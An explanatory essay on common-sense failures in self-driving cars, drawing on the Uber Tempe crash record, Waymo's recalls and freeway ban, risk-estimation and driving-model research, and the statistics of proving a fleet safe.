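On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself using a system Uber was developing, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what the system had recorded.

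| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
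| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor failure, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its prediction of her path depended heavily on the label it gave her. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's path.

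Uber's software lacked two pieces of everyday knowledge. The first is that people cross roads where there is no crossing. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The second is that an object is still the same object when its label changes, which is close to the permanence that infants expect. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

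Either piece of knowledge might have saved her. The system first labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 50 metres away, based on its recorded speeds. Braking within the system's own limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres.

The crash also had causes unrelated to common sense. The operator looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact, while her phone was streaming a television show. Uber could review its operators' behavior but rarely did. The crash is therefore evidence that a system's lack of common sense can contribute to a death, along with unstable recognition and poor supervision.

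### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. When it recalls the taxis' software, it must explain the fault to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars. Some stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. These cars had evidently recognised the bus as something to stop for.

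NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 cars prompted by flooding. On 20 April 2026, a car with nobody inside reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The system had identified the hazard but underestimated the risk, so a better detector would not have helped.

The third recall is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area in which they drove between cones into closed lanes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area events, Waymo says the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. "Failed to recognise" is also ambiguous,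 because a car might miss the cones or detect every cone without inferring that the lane is closed.

These records make it implausible that poor sensing explains all failures in use. They can't show what share of failures comes from missing common sense, because they cover only faults that led to a recall at one company, which wrote the explanations itself.

### What happened after the fixes

An engineer could say in one sentence what the cars should have done in each of these cases, but making the cars do it everywhere is harder.

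Waymo finished updating its cars to handle school buses on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record, an online registry, the agency said that most of the reported incidents happened after the update.

The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the query came nearly twelve months after it. At a constant rate, about 85% of incidents would have come after the update, so "most" could have come after it even if the update greatly reduced the rate.

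Part of the difficulty is that the same rule has to work in many situations. In the incident that led NHTSA to investigate, a car approached from a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. A rule requiring cars to wait behind a stopped school bus would not have covered this.

Incidents also continued after the work-zone update. By 29 June 2026, all the affected cars had software meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. These counts can't show whether incidents became rarer without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update.

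California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributes the decision to two events, one in which three cars entered an active construction closure and another in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

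The remedy in the latest recall is also to keep the cars off freeways, for now. For floods, Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Both measures reduce the danger without adding common sense to the car.

### New errors from sensible rules

The school-bus fault began with a sensible rule that Waymo's cars should not get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report, the rule caused no such trouble until August 2025, when a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car moved on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions.

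The courtesy rule had not changed, so testing it alone would not have revealed the fault. The rule became dangerous because another part of the system started giving it different inputs. The corrections that logic rules made in Kimbrell and colleagues' simulated recordings could have failed in the same way.

The work-zone recall suggests a second way that danger reasoning can cause harm. If the software gives too much weight to avoiding one hazard, the car may drive into another. Developers who add a hazard to a system therefore also have to rank it against the existing ones, which is harder than describing it.

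Needless braking is the most obvious new error to expect, and Uber had already designed its system to guard against it. When the system detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Braking at the system's limit from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

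Uber's records also contain 37 earlier crashes and other incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This is consistent with Mitchell's claim that self-driving cars brake when no human driver would. But cars also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights, and the NTSB does not report how many of the 25 incidents followed needless braking.

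### Weighing an error by its effect on the planned path

Since most alarms are false when hazards are rare, a car that braked for every suspected problem would be unusable and sometimes dangerous. One remedy is to react only to errors that matter for where the car is going. Failing to detect a car in the lane ahead may lead to a crash, while missing one on a road that the planned path never meets has no effect on the drive.

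Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn this idea into a calculation with three steps:

1. A monitor looks for signs of a perception error, for example when the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not.
2. The system constructs a plausible alternative scene, in this case one that contains the obstacle.
3. A prediction model generates possible futures for both scenes, assuming that the car keeps to its planned path. Each future gets a cost, which is higher the closer the car comes to a collision.

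The relative scenario risk is then

risk = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the cost in the scene as the system perceives it, B is the cost in the alternative scene, and θ is the highest acceptable cost. In words, it is the probability that the planned path is dangerous in the alternative scene, given that it looks safe in the perceived one.

Suppose the system compares 100 pairs of futures and sets θ so that 95 of the futures in the perceived scene are acceptable (all counts here are invented). If the missed obstacle is in the car's lane, 57 of those 95 might become unacceptable in the alternative scene, a risk of 57/95, or 0.60. If the obstacle is on a side road, 2 might become unacceptable, a risk of 0.02. The car should brake or change its path in the first case and drive on in the second.

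Costs A and B are related because the two scenes are mostly the same, so the researchers use a copula, a statistical tool that models how two quantities vary together, including at their extremes. They tested the method on 100 scenarios with perception errors, which they built in the driving simulator NuPlan. The method's F1 score was twice that of the best existing method. One existing approach is far too cautious because it assumes that other road users will try to collide with the car.

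The method suits the Tempe crash. The system's label for the object kept changing, but a pedestrian walking across the road was one plausible alternative. The planned path would have been dangerous in that case, so choosing the right response did not require identifying the correct label.

The method alone is not enough for the ball in the road, because it assumes that at least one component has produced the right answer, and no sensor detects a child behind a parked car. Other researchers add possible hidden road users to the alternative scenes. Common sense could make a hidden child more probable in those scenes when a ball appears. The risk estimate also depends on the prediction model. If that model does not predict that children will run after balls, the estimate will be too low, however precise the statistics are.

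### Driving with and without written reasons

Researchers can test whether explicit reasoning improves driving by comparing models that differ only in that reasoning. Open-loop tests compare a model's planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. In closed-loop tests, the model's actions change what it sees next, so a small early mistake can grow into a crash, as it can on a road.

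NVIDIA made this comparison for its driving model, which writes a short reason before it plans a path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports open-loop error as the average distance, over about six seconds, between the recorded path and the closest of six planned paths. The table compares models trained on paths alone with models trained on paths and written reasons.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Error, paths only (m) | Error, with reasons (m) |
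|---|---|---|---|
| General, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.955 |
| General, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.908 |
| General, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.794 |
| Challenging, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.868 |

The largest gain, about 13%, came on the challenging scenes, where reasoning should matter most. But a version trained only on short labels for the manoeuvre, without reasons, had an error of 0.928 on those scenes. Naming what the car should do therefore accounts for about half of the gain, and the reasons for at most the other half.

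In closed-loop simulation, the model that also gave reasons left the road 35% less often than the version that only planned paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also ran the model in a car on real roads, where the main results it reports are a 99-millisecond response time and successful city driving. These results show that the model is fast enough for a car, but the reductions in dangerous events were measured in simulation.

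It is also uncertain whether the written reasons influence the driving at all. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in October 2026 on four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They left the camera images alone and rewrote the model's own reason before it planned the path. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the way ahead was clear. Because any change of wording might shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

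effect of meaning = change in path after the altered reason − change in path after the paraphrase

Altering the meaning changed the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. In 425 cases across three of the models, the researchers also edited out of the images the objects that a model had given as its reason for acting. They conclude from both experiments that the written reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. An earlier study by Song and colleagues, which they summarise, found that models trained without written reasoning could still plan well.

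NVIDIA's gains can still be real, because learning to write reasons may improve the model's internal representation of a scene, and the path may depend on that representation rather than on the text. NVIDIA also rewards the model during training when the reason and the path match, but they can match without the path depending on the reason, because both depend on the same image.

Ignoring a false sentence can be safer than acting on it. If the camera shows a pedestrian, a car should not speed up because its model wrote that the road is clear. The weak connection between the written reason and the planned path matters more when the reason includes something the cameras do not show. A model might correctly write that a child could follow the ball and still plan the same path. Similarly, the household robots in Chang and colleagues' test caused harm that the models could describe when asked.

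### Crash rates of driverless fleets

The strongest evidence that driverless cars are safe comes from the fleets themselves. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By 2026 the company was also claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Both figures are Waymo's own, but differences this large would be hard to explain by small flaws in the comparison.

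Neither figure can be credited to common sense in particular. A fleet's crash rate reflects every difference between its cars and human drivers. The cars have several kinds of sensor and detailed maps, and alcohol and phones don't impair their driving. Waymo's recall reports also mention remote assistance and limits on where and when the cars drive. Any of these could reduce crashes without a better understanding of danger.

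To measure the effect of a common-sense component, a company would have to run its software with and without the component, changing nothing else, on the same roads over the same period. Waymo's published totals do not include that comparison, so they cannot be used to estimate how much, if anything, such a component contributes.

The fleet figures and the recalls are compatible because crash rates do not count dangerous driving that causes no crash. A car can drive past a stopped school bus a dozen times without hitting anyone, but a child may step out the next time.

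### How many miles a proof takes

Serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet needs a long time to prove an improvement. Suppose that crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough crash-free miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

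e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a company needs about 300 million miles without an event to show a rate below one event per 100 million miles. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles. The example is realistic because slightly more than one person dies per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads.

If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would cover 300 million miles in about 16 months. But the company would release new software during that time, and a release can introduce a danger that earlier versions did not have. The school-bus fault, for example, arrived with a release of 20 August 2025, and Waymo began installing the correction on 5 November. At the same invented mileage, the 3,067 affected cars would have driven about 32 million miles between those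 dates, a tenth of what the rule requires. Miles from older software are useful evidence about a new version only if the changes did not affect safety, which is what the company is trying to find out.

Comparing two versions takes far more driving. Suppose a common-sense component reduced fatal crashes by 25%, from 1 to 0.75 per 100 million miles. Each version would need to drive about 22 billion miles for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

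More frequent events are easier to study. If close encounters happened once in 100,000 miles, 22 million miles with each version would be enough to detect the same 25% reduction. A regulator that wanted fewer than one work-zone incursion per million freeway miles could ask for 3 million miles without one. Paoletto reports that Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before returning to California's freeways.

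Evaluations that count frequent events instead of injuries need evidence that reducing those events also reduces injuries. A component that makes a car brake earlier might prevent many near misses in front but cause more collisions from behind. Simulators can provide billions of miles of driving, but the results depend on which hazards the developers included and how realistically the simulated people behave.

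### Larger models and independent brakes

Some of this effort may be unnecessary if larger models learn common sense without it. NVIDIA reports consistent improvement as its driving model grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Language models' answers to direct questions show that they have also learned a great deal about danger without hand-written rules. On this view, the next generation of models will make such rules and special training sets obsolete.

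In NVIDIA's own table, larger models had lower error only when they had also been trained to write reasons. A sixfold increase in size left the error almost unchanged for models trained only on paths, at 0.971 and 0.976 metres, but reduced it from 0.955 to 0.908 metres for models that also learned to write reasons. Two sizes on one open-loop test are thin evidence, and much larger models may behave differently. Still, even the strongest models of late 2026 caused harm in Chang and colleagues' household test, so increasing size alone had not solved the problem by then.

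By contrast, Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that the safety of warehouse robots should not depend on a model's understanding at all. He accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient but wants the safety system to be independent of the AI that steers the robot. One such system would be a certified scanner that stops the robot whenever something comes too close, without identifying it. Engineers can test such a device thoroughly because it has only one simple task.

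The Tempe crash offers some support for this. Uber's converted Volvo came with its own automatic emergency brake, which did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the brake switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Running both systems together would also have taken extra engineering. Volvo and Uber considered them incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

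An independent brake reacts to objects in or near the car's path, so it would not slow the car for a ball that has already rolled clear or keep it waiting at a school bus while the road ahead is empty. Stopping is also a safer default in a warehouse than on a freeway, where a stationary car endangers the traffic behind it.
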